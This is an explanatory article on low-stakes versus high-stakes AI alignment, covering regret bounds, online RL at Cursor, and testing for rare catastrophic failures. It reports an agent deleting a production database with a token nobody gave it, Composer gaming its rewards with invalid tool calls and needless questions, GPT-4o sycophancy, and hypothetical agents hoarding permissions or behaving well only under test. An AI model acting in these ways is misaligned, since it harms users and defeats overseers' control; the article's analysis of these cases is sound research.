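# Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment, and asking a human before acting

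## What are low-stakes and high-stakes alignment?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Researchers often divide the problem by how much damage a single decision can do. In the low-stakes setting, any small number of decisions matters little, and only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts. In the high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can cause harm that later good behaviour cannot make up for. Researchers usually call such harm a catastrophe. Examples range from a wiped database with no copy to a fatal medical error to the loss of human control over AI.

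The distinction matters because developers mostly correct AI systems by training them on their mistakes. This method works only after a mistake has happened, and some mistakes are too harmful to let happen even once.

### Training on feedback

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. To train a model on feedback, developers let it produce varied outputs, give each one a score (the reward), and adjust the weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, or RL.

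The Tab feature in the code editor Cursor is a small and nearly complete example. It predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the scoring with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent, without anyone having to write a rule for when to show nothing. The real reward is more complicated, but the version of Tab trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous version, and programmers accepted them 28 per cent more often.

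Most developers train a model before release and then keep its weights fixed until the next version. Cursor trains Tab online, meaning that training continues during deployment, on the decisions the system actually faces. In September 2025, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. Researchers call this delay latency and write it as k, the number of decisions a system makes before feedback on an earlier decision has changed it. At Tab's volume, k is about 25 to 33 million requests. The stake per decision, written ρ, is the largest difference in value that any one decision can make. For Tab, the delay hardly matters because ρ is only about a second of a programmer's attention.

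Feedback also has to be right. Tab is an unusually easy case because programmers can tell at a glance whether a suggested line is the one they wanted. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the interviewer Daniel Filan gives a harder hypothetical case, in which Amazon appoints a robot as chief executive and wants to reward it for decisions that serve the company's long-run profit. The people giving the rewards could not have made those decisions themselves, and they cannot be sure they are evaluating them correctly. Scalable oversight research addresses this problem by looking for methods that help people judge AI outputs that are too hard or too numerous to judge unaided, mostly to supply a training signal.

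### A rejected suggestion and a deleted database

Cursor also runs agents, AI systems that carry out actions such as running commands instead of only proposing text. In April 2026, one of them made a much bigger mistake. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its public register of AI incidents, reports that an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task. In nine seconds, it deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours.

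PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway, and Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, in effect a password for programs, in a file on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a deletion command to Railway's API, the interface through which software gives the service instructions. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It had concluded that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The API carried out the command immediately, with no way to undo it, and the backups also disappeared from the customer's screen.

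The OECD entry lists significant data loss, but Railway recovered the database in full, as the news site Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway keeps its own offsite copies in case of fire or hardware failure, whatever backups a customer has set up. Without those copies, the case would fit the standard picture of the high-stakes setting, in which an agent can delete a company's only backup. Retraining the model afterward might make a second deletion less likely, but it would not restore the lost data. By contrast, a bad Tab suggestion only requires the programmer to reject it, and that rejection is also the feedback that corrects the mistake.

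The same incident shows that the stakes depend on where a system acts and what it has permission to do, not just on whether it is autocomplete or an agent. If the same deletion had been made through Railway's web dashboard, it would have been delayed for 48 hours, and the customer could have cancelled it during that time. The model would have made the same error but done almost no harm. The live data would also have been safe if the token had given access only to a test environment. Prisma, a maker of database tools, accounts for such differences in its advice for coding agents. An agent must never reset a database, drop a schema (the structure that holds the tables) or delete data without explicit confirmation from a human, unless the database is a throwaway one set up for the task.

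How quickly people review the work also matters. A 48-hour window protects only customers who notice the deletion within 48 hours. They will notice that their website is down, but they may not notice a missing archive that nobody opens until the end of the tax year.

So the stakes depend on the whole deployment: the model, its permissions, the reversibility of its actions and the speed of review. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API, which lowered the stakes for every agent on the platform without any change to a model's weights. The model's capability also affects the stakes. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it, and a more capable agent will presumably find more ways to get access it wasn't given, widening the gap between the permissions people think they have granted and the ones the agent can actually use.

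### Where the distinction comes from

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out the high-stakes case first. In 2016 he proposed a model of learning with catastrophes, where a catastrophe is an event so bad that people will not accept it even once. His example was a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In the model, an agent acts through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript, which is a full list of what the agent observed and did. A judge can rule whether any transcript is catastrophic. During training, the judge is freely available and rules on invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the world. The judge is unavailable once the agent is acting for real, because nobody has time to review each proposed action.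 If the agent then produces even one catastrophic transcript, the learner has failed outright. A learner's performance is measured by its probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward it collects if it doesn't fail. It is compared with the best policy (roughly, the best way of choosing actions) among those that never make a catastrophic decision.

Christiano wanted the judge to count a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in response to observations that could plausibly arise. If the judge looked only at outcomes, the problem would have no solution, because an unrestricted environment can produce a disaster however well the agent behaves. The judge must also be able to recognise a catastrophic decision. A person can do this for weak systems, but a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless. For that case, Christiano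 called for a judge made up of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the learner.

With unlimited rulings from such a judge, the problem would be easy in theory. Before every real episode, developers would run the agent through all possible environments, train it against any catastrophe that occurred, and repeat until none did. There are far too many possible environments to do this in practice, so Christiano proposed adversarial training instead, in which an opponent searches for situations where the agent fails and the developers train the agent on them.

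Five years later Christiano approached the problem from the opposite direction, under the name low-stakes alignment. Researchers already divided alignment into choosing a good objective for the system and making sure the trained system pursues that objective robustly, including in unfamiliar situations. Christiano thought this division was too vague to work with and wanted an assumption that would cleanly separate the first task from the second. Assuming low stakes separates them because, although the system may behave badly for a while when the world changes and it meets inputs unlike its training data, retraining corrects it before it does much harm. Researchers can then focus on finding a good objective to train on, without treating robustness as a separate problem. Success means low regret, where regret is the value lost compared with a reference, here an aligned model. Christiano gave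 a formal bound on regret in terms of ρ, k and the number of decisions.

The low-stakes assumption is strong because it requires that no AI system anywhere can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. It is an assumption about the world where people release the system, so a developer cannot satisfy it by supposing that the system is well behaved. The setting can also be unsafe even when the assumption holds. Christiano pictured a society with so many safeguards that every large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and pointed out that things could still go badly wrong if people did not understand the pieces.

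Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, studied the high-stakes case in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They define a high-stakes setting as one with a measure of average performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in deployment. As in the 2016 model, they assume a process that reliably detects catastrophes, but this process is too expensive to run all the time. A developer might pay people to look closely at a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not at hundreds of millions in deployment. The system can then fail in deployment because the inputs differ from those in training, or because the failure is so rare that it never came up in training. In their experiment, a story generator had to avoid any injury to a character, which served as a harmless stand-in for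 catastrophe.

Speaking to Filan that year, Ziegler described a task for each setting and credited the breakdown to Christiano. In the low-stakes setting, the task is scalable oversight, which means providing a good training signal for work that people find hard to evaluate. In the high-stakes setting, it is to get a system that behaves well every time, or very nearly, while the expensive oversight is not running. Filan suggested that solving both would by construction make everything fine, and Ziegler said that was the hope, at least for alignment problems. Ziegler also doubted that the low-stakes setting would last, because a really intelligent system with almost any ability to influence the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions. If so, permissions and undo buttons will offer less protection as systems improve.

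### When a person judges

Human judgement can enter at three moments, and it helps to place them around a single action, say the deletion of a database.

The earliest is training, in which a person scores the model's outputs and the scores change what the model tends to do from then on. Online training repeats this throughout deployment, but training on any given deletion still affects only decisions made k or more steps later.

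A person can also review an action after the agent has taken it, and reverse it if possible. Railway's 48-hour delay is meant to allow this. How long the review takes to come depends on the work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that users of Composer, Cursor's own coding model, typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour. The researchers expect the wait to stretch to several hours or more as agents take on longer tasks.

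The remaining opportunity comes just before the action. In decision-time deference, the agent stops and lets a person choose, approve or refuse. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's built-in assistant works this way, holding every destructive operation until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI (2025) sets a less strict requirement in the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. An assistant told to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files, so it should work out which actions depend heavily on a guess about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In the theoretical literature, the person who answers is called the mentor, and either shows what they would do or rules on what the agent proposes. If no mentor is available, the agent needs a fallback action, which is a safe default such as doing nothing.

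Deference restores the agent's access to a judge when it acts, which the 2016 model removed. The protection this provides depends on two rates. The ask rate, r, is the share of its intended harmful actions that the agent asks a person about first. The catch rate, a, is the share of those proposals that the person stops. Deference prevents a share of intended harm equal to r × a, so an agent that always asks a person who always says yes is no safer than one that never asks.

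Training also affects when a model asks a human. At one point Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward never penalised code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. The PocketOS agent had the opposite fault of acting without asking anyone.

Continued training can improve an agent's later decisions, but it cannot undo the damage from a decision already made. Can a person's judgement just before the agent acts prevent such damage, and can it still do so when the agent understands the action better than that person does?

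## Why can continued training be enough when no single action is catastrophic?

When no single decision can do much harm, developers can correct a system's mistakes after it makes them. If each decision can lose at most ρ, the k decisions the system makes on a new kind of input before the first correction can lose at most ρk in total, and further training should then reduce the losses. Developers do not have to foresee every unusual input, because they can train on unusual inputs after they appear. Christiano makes this idea precise in his argument for low-stakes alignment by adding up the losses over a whole deployment.

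### Splitting the total loss into single decisions

At each step t, from 1 to T, the system receives an input xₜ and produces an output yₜ. Christiano defines Uₜ(y) as the total value people can expect if the system produces y at step t and then behaves as an aligned model would at every later step. Uₜ(y) includes the consequences of y however late they appear. If an agent deletes an archive that nobody opens until the end of the tax year, the loss counts against the decision to delete it. The stake ρ is the largest possible difference in U between two outputs at the same step.

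Write zₜ for the output an aligned model would produce at step t, given everything that has happened so far. A system that was aligned from the start would achieve U₁(z₁), and the regret is the gap between this and the value the real system achieves. Producing yₜ and then behaving well from the next step on is the same thing as arriving at the next step and making the aligned choice there. So, on average,

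Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(zₜ₊₁).

Now add up the losses Uₜ(zₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) over all the steps. Every value in between appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the first and the last remain, and the difference between them is the regret:

total regret = sum over all t of [Uₜ(zₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)].

Suppose an aligned model would achieve a value of 100 over three decisions. The system's first decision loses 2, so the best it can still achieve is 98. Its second decision is the aligned one and loses nothing. Its third loses 1, so it ends with 97. The total regret is 3, the sum of 2, 0 and 1.

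Each term compares two outputs in a situation the system actually reached. Developers can therefore train on decisions made in those situations, without working out what would have happened under an aligned system.

Christiano's goal is to keep total regret within a fixed constant times ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). If the system makes four times as many decisions, this limit only doubles, so the average regret allowed per decision halves. The bound cannot cover a system that corrupts its own training, because the correction would never arrive and the delay k would be infinite.

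### Why gradient descent can meet the goal

Developers usually adjust a model's weights by stochastic gradient descent. They use a sample of outputs to estimate which small change to the weights would reduce the loss, a number for how bad the outputs are, and they make that change. Researchers in online learning, the theory of making decisions one after another with feedback along the way, have proved that gradient descent works well when the loss is convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill from any point leads towards the lowest point and not into a shallow dip elsewhere.

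*Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025) includes a proof of the standard bound. Let D be the largest distance between any two settings of the weights, G the steepest slope of the loss and η the size of the training steps. Compared with the best fixed setting of the weights, the regret after T decisions is at most

D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The first part is the loss from moving from the starting weights to good ones, which is high if the steps are small. The second is the loss from overreacting to individual pieces of feedback, which is high if they are large. Setting η to D/(G√T) balances the two, for a total of DG√T. The loss from any single decision is at most DG, so DG corresponds to ρ, and the result has the form Christiano wants for k = 1.

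The best weights for an AI system change over time, both because the inputs change and because Christiano compares the model at each step with an aligned model of matching competence, which also improves during training. The same proof covers a moving target if D²/(2η) becomes (D/η)(D/2 + P), where P is the total distance the target travels. With the best step size, the bound is then G√(TD(D + 2P)). If the target moves by a hundredth of D at every decision, the average bound per decision settles at about 14 per cent of the maximum loss, however long training continues. Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret*, prove a bound of this kind that also holds when feedback arrives late. Continued training can therefore be enough when the world drifts slowly or changes abruptly now and then, but the theoretical guarantee is much weaker when the world changes substantially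 at every step.

To use this result for a real deployment, developers need an objective that scores outputs by their true value, which scalable oversight has to supply. The loss must also behave roughly like a convex loss under gradient descent, and training must be able to find the aligned model.

### How much loss the bound permits

If every decision goes as badly as possible, the system loses ρT. With all constants set to one, the bound on the loss is ρk√T, which is useful only when it is less than ρT, so T must exceed k². When k = 100 and T = 1,000,000, k√T is 100,000, so the bound allows a loss of up to a tenth of ρT.

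If a fleet of agents makes 1,000 decisions a minute and its developer retrains it every five hours, k is 300,000 and T must exceed 90 billion. The fleet would need about 171 years to make that many decisions, and until then the bound gives no information. Cursor's Tab, with a k of at least 25 million, would need more than 4,000 years, but retraining visibly improved it.

For convex losses, delay increases regret far less than Christiano's formula allows. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) shows why. The developer runs k copies of the learner in rotation, so that the first copy makes decisions 1, k + 1, 2k + 1 and so on. By a copy's next turn, the feedback on its previous decision has arrived, so it can learn as if there were no delay. Each copy makes T/k decisions and has a regret of order √(T/k), so the k copies together have a regret of order k√(T/k), which equals √(kT).

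*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) achieves the same rate with a single learner. Apart from constant factors, no method can guarantee a better rate for all sequences of convex losses with a fixed delay. The table compares the two bounds.

| Deployment | Decisions (T) | ρk√T compared with ρT | ρ√(kT) compared with ρT |
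|---|---|---|---|
| k = 100 | 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| Fleet after one day, k = 300,000 | 1.44 million | 250 times as large | 46% |
| Fleet after one year | 526 million | 13 times as large | 2.4% |
| Fleet after 171 years | 90 billion | 100% | 0.2% |

The better bound becomes useful once T exceeds k, which for the fleet takes five hours instead of 171 years. The bound improves again if every loss also curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose regret then grows roughly as k log T, and the developer does not have to know in advance how curved the losses are. With k = 100 and a million decisions, the regret is about 0.14 per cent of the total stake.

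All these figures assume that the developer learns the slope of the loss at the current weights. When the only feedback is a single number for the loss, Ryabchenko and colleagues obtain a bound with an extra term that grows as T^(3/4). Reinforcement learning falls between the two cases, because developers can get a noisy estimate of the slope by comparing the scores of varied outputs.

### Does the argument carry over to neural networks?

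The loss of a neural network is not convex, so none of these guarantees applies to it directly. *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* (Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies losses that are not convex in the model's own weights but become convex after a change of coordinates. Gradient descent keeps its √T regret for some changes of coordinates, but for at least one other, an adversary who picks the losses can make the regret grow in proportion to T, so the average regret per round does not shrink toward zero. No deterministic method can rule this out for non-convex losses in general. Ordinary users do not choose each input to defeat the learner, so the worst case may be rare in practice, but a proof for neural networks would need some further assumption about their losses.

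Christiano accepted that there was no proof but gave reasons to expect a similar bound. If gradient descent cannot find some especially good set of weights, that limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the trained model should be compared with the best aligned model that training can reach, not the best one that could exist. He also argued that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an equally competent unaligned one. That explanation would give developers most of what they need to argue that training keeps regret low. The experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with this view, and he said he would revise it if later ones were not.

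For the argument to apply, an alignment method has to ensure that training finds aligned models at least as easily as competent but misaligned ones. Otherwise, regret relative to the aligned model can stay high even with a perfect objective.

Retraining also has to keep working for as long as the system is in use, but language models can become slower to learn as training continues. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested this by training models on eight languages in turn, using five billion tokens (fragments of words) of each, and repeating the cycle as many as 48 times. After each cycle, a copy of the model was trained on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages, to measure how quickly its predictions improved. Every model eventually became slower to learn. The smallest, with 5 million and 12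 million weights, slowed after the first cycle, while one with 83 million did not slow until after the seventh. Larger models took longer to slow down, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size. The slowdown also occurred when the mix of languages stayed the same throughout, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

The largest model in these experiments had 314 million weights. Composer 2, a version of Cursor's coding model, started from a base model with 1.04 trillion, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A developer can also start again from a fresh base model when an old one stops learning well. Loss of plasticity therefore looks more like an ongoing difficulty with continued training than a refutation of Christiano's argument.

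### When the objective is wrong

Nobody can compute Uₜ exactly, because the best decision may depend on facts that people learn only years later. Christiano therefore aims only for a system that does as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people can know at the time. This still requires someone to score the outputs, and the scores will sometimes be wrong.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, add a term for these errors. Their proposed method of oversight is debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides which of them is right. They write ε′ for the largest share of outputs that can still be mistaken after this training has succeeded. As part of a longer safety case for AI research agents, they suggest a regret bound of

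O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term is the loss from learning and the second is the loss from imperfect oversight. Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision, ρk/√T + ρε′. As T grows, the learning term shrinks towards zero and the oversight term stays constant. With k = 100 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the two terms are equal at 100 million decisions. At 10 billion decisions, the oversight term is ten times as large as the learning term. If the sharper √(kT) replaces k√T, the two are already equal at one million. Once the terms are equal, more training on the same feedback can do little to reduce the average loss, and the developer has to improve the oversight or lower the stakes.

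The formula is pessimistic because it counts the full ρ for every mistake. Buhl and colleagues chose this deliberately because nobody can predict where the judge will go wrong or how much harm will follow. They expect random errors to average out over training. Systematic errors are more dangerous, for instance if human judges tend to accept claims that play on their biases or emotions. A model that keeps training against such a judge can learn to exploit the bias, because doing so is rewarded every time. Training may also raise ρ by making the system more capable.

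### Learning from live use

Cursor's training of Composer on real sessions comes close to the setting Christiano had in mind. Jackson and colleagues report that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained. The rewards are still noisy, and the engineers need large batches of data to see progress. When they compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the model's edits survived in the users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent.

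Live sessions are valuable mainly because they contain real users, who are much harder to simulate than a computer. Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding sessions. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated session from a real one, and then tries tricks that might earn a better reward. Training on real sessions closes the gap between practice and deployment, which is the benefit Christiano's argument relies on. Cursor still uses simulation heavily, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

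The live rewards also had gaps. Composer makes tool calls to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer exploited a similar gap by asking needless clarifying questions, and its rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction.

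Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want working code and react when they do not get it. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be a better model. Christiano's argument relies on the same condition, an accurate objective, but in both of these cases the reward did not capture what users wanted. More training on the same reward would only have strengthened both habits, so engineers had to notice the problem and rewrite the reward.

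OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, had a flaw of the same kind. It made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the flaw partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

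OpenAI's standard tests looked good but did not track sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user data and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted.

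The episode partly fits the low-stakes picture, because OpenAI could reverse the release and did so within days. But the correction came from that reversal rather than from continued training. The model was doing well by the measures OpenAI was using, and further training on the same mixture of rewards would have kept the flattery.

Some of the conversations were also probably not low-stakes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and someone who acts on an impulse the model encouraged may be unable to undo the action. The average loss per conversation may have been very small, but ρ measures the loss in the worst conversation.

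OpenAI concluded it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should make the objective more accurate (lower ε′), but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure (higher k). Cursor also expects feedback on longer tasks to be slower but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

The formulas give a rough idea of when it is worthwhile to wait for better feedback. Suppose the developer of the fleet above waits five days for feedback instead of five hours. Using √(kT), the learning term over the first year rises from 2.4 to about 12 per cent of the total stake, so the wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than nine percentage points. Over ten years, a reduction of three points is enough. For a long deployment, slow and accurate feedback can therefore be better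 than fast and misleading feedback, provided the stakes stay low during the wait.

### Harm in small steps

The total loss can be large even when ρ is small, which is why Christiano's heavily safeguarded society could still go badly wrong. Suppose a million decisions can each lose at most a millionth of everything people value. If oversight gets 30 per cent of them wrong, the error term allows a loss of 30 per cent of everything. Retraining would not prevent this, because people would keep rewarding bad steps that look good to them.

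Buhl and colleagues illustrate this problem with a hypothetical AI research agent that writes papers in which every claim is true but the framing is slightly misleading. A judge who checks the claims one at a time would approve them all. They call such errors "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful" and say catching them may require methods other than debate. In their proposed deployment, developers reset the agent's datacentre after each batch of work, partly to keep errors from building on one another.

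Some harms can also build up without any measurable loss at first. Uₜ is calculated on the assumption that the system behaves well after step t, so a step that is dangerous only in combination with later bad steps adds no loss when the system takes it. For example, an agent might gather access permissions over many months, each for a plausible reason, and then misuse them all at once. Gathering them would have been harmless if the agent had gone on to use them well, so the whole loss falls on the final step, and by then ρ is no longer small. A deployment can therefore go from low-stakes to high-stakes without any decision that looks harmful at the time, and developers who rely on continued training have to keep re-estimating ρ as permissions and capabilities grow.

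One reader looking back on Christiano's proposal nevertheless judged that existing techniques mostly solve low-stakes alignment, even without anything close to a formal proof, and therefore mostly solve the problem of choosing a good objective. As support, the reader pointed out that many accounts of AI risk now depend more on a deceptive system changing the world abruptly and irreversibly.

That shift is weak evidence, since researchers may turn to abrupt catastrophes simply because they find them more worrying. Composer is better evidence, because Cursor found and fixed the faults in its rewards while the product improved. But Composer's users can run the code and see whether it works. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong case for safety along these lines for research that people cannot easily check, even with low stakes. They did not know how to guarantee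 that a model tries its best strategies during training instead of holding some back, and they expected good human judgements to be among the hardest parts to secure. The optimistic view is convincing for a code edit that a programmer can test within the hour, but much less so for the decisions of Filan's robot chief executive, which nobody can score with confidence and which may take years to play out.

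## What fails when one action can do irreversible harm?

Christiano's argument depends on every decision being low-stakes. Suppose instead that an agent looks after the only copy of a company's records and can delete them with one command. Regret is still the sum of the losses from single decisions, and a bound of ρk√T may still hold. But ρ is now the full value of the records, and k and √T are both at least 1, so the agent could delete all the records without exceeding the bound. A longer deployment helps in the low-stakes setting but not here, because the records are worth the same however many decisions the agent makes.

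Retraining comes too late if the model causes irreversible harm the first time it sees a dangerous input. Developers can train it on invented cases beforehand, but they must foresee the dangerous ones, and the model may still act differently on unfamiliar inputs or behave well only when it detects a test. Good average results give little reassurance because, as the Alignment Research Center points out in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, very harmful events.

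Christiano started with low stakes partly because he thought researchers did not yet quite know how to formulate catastrophes.

### From a sum of payoffs to a product of chances

In standard online learning, each decision earns a payoff and the learner tries to make the sum large. A mistake costs its own payoff and nothing more. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum with a product. Their payoff μₜ is the chance of getting through decision t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Over T decisions,

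chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

If any one of these chances is zero, the product is zero, however good the others are.

A system that makes 100,000 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, will make about ten mistakes on average. Getting 99.99 per cent of decisions right is excellent when mistakes do little harm. But if every mistake is a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.005 per cent. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, the chance of error per decision has to be about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times lower.

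Steady improvement may not be enough either. Suppose retraining reduces the chance of an error at decision t to 1 per cent divided by √t. By the millionth decision, the chance has fallen to 0.001 per cent.

| Decisions so far | Average error rate | Chance of no catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 14% |
| 1 million | 0.002% | 1 in 480 million |

This system succeeds by the usual standard of online learning, because its average error rate tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, which requires the total gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's to tend to zero as the planned number of decisions grows. An agent that expects to make more decisions has to take less risk on each.

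The figure of 0.005 per cent assumes that decisions are independent, although the product formula itself does not. Errors can also cluster. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a fault that makes it fail every time, and the rest never fail. The average error rate is again 1 in 10,000, yet 99.99 per cent of deployments avoid catastrophe. To work out the risk, developers therefore need to know how errors are distributed as well as their average rate.

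Benchmarks for AI agents mostly report averages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 per cent. It scores safety separately by multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity and subtracting the result from 1. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one, so an agent that commits minor violations in 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits grave ones in 1 per cent. Giving both agents the same score may be reasonable when harms add up, but it is misleading when a grave violation ends the deployment. Aviation regulators set a separate target for the worst outcome, one catastrophic error per billion flight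 hours.

### Can testing find the rare failure?

A developer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 10 million needs about 30 million independent trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, which is a large test by current standards. But they set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent, 300 times the rate in the example above. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing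 it even once is roughly 10 per cent.

Most of the forecasts for more common behaviours came within a small factor of the real rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product. This behaviour did no serious harm, but if the same 21-fold underestimate applied to an irreversible harm, a forecast total risk of 1 per cent would really be about 19 per cent.

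Agents are harder to test because their behaviour depends on the systems they act on. If developers run an unreleased agent on live systems, the test can leak or destroy data. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate those systems' responses, with access to the original code and records of past responses. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Imitating the systems makes testing agents safer, but it does not make a one-in-10-million failure easier to find.

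Developers can also extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if no bad answer has appeared yet. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises regularly as the number of prompts grows, which makes extrapolation possible. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, and useful for deciding which failures to fix first. But it is a weak guarantee, because with a tenfold underestimate, a forecast total risk of 1 per cent would really be nearly 10 per cent.

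The forecasts also assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as the testers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates for one severe behaviour, runaway use of computing resources, varied substantially with both the mix of prompts and the model.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called Heaven or Hell, which an agent could not solve even with unlimited skill at learning from experience. The agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and neither can be undone. The agent cannot tell from its past observations which is which.

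No learner can solve this, because the agent finds out which action leads to Heaven only after choosing. Two worlds might differ only in whether the left or right action leads there. The agent has seen the same things in both worlds before it chooses, so it picks left with the same probability, q, in both. It therefore ends up in Hell with probability q in one world and 1 − q in the other. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds it goes to Hell with probability at least 1/2. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, the agent's expected regret in that world is at least T/2.

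Caution helps only partly. If the agent can also do nothing, for a modest reward, it can avoid Hell, but it will never reach Heaven, so its regret still grows in proportion to T. People may gladly accept that loss when Hell is bad enough. They still have to know that doing nothing is safe, which the agent could not have learned by trying it either.

Some proofs avoid the problem by redefining regret as the gap between how the agent does and the best it could do from its current state. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad. Christiano's definition does not have this flaw, because Uₜ attributes the whole later loss to the decision that caused it.

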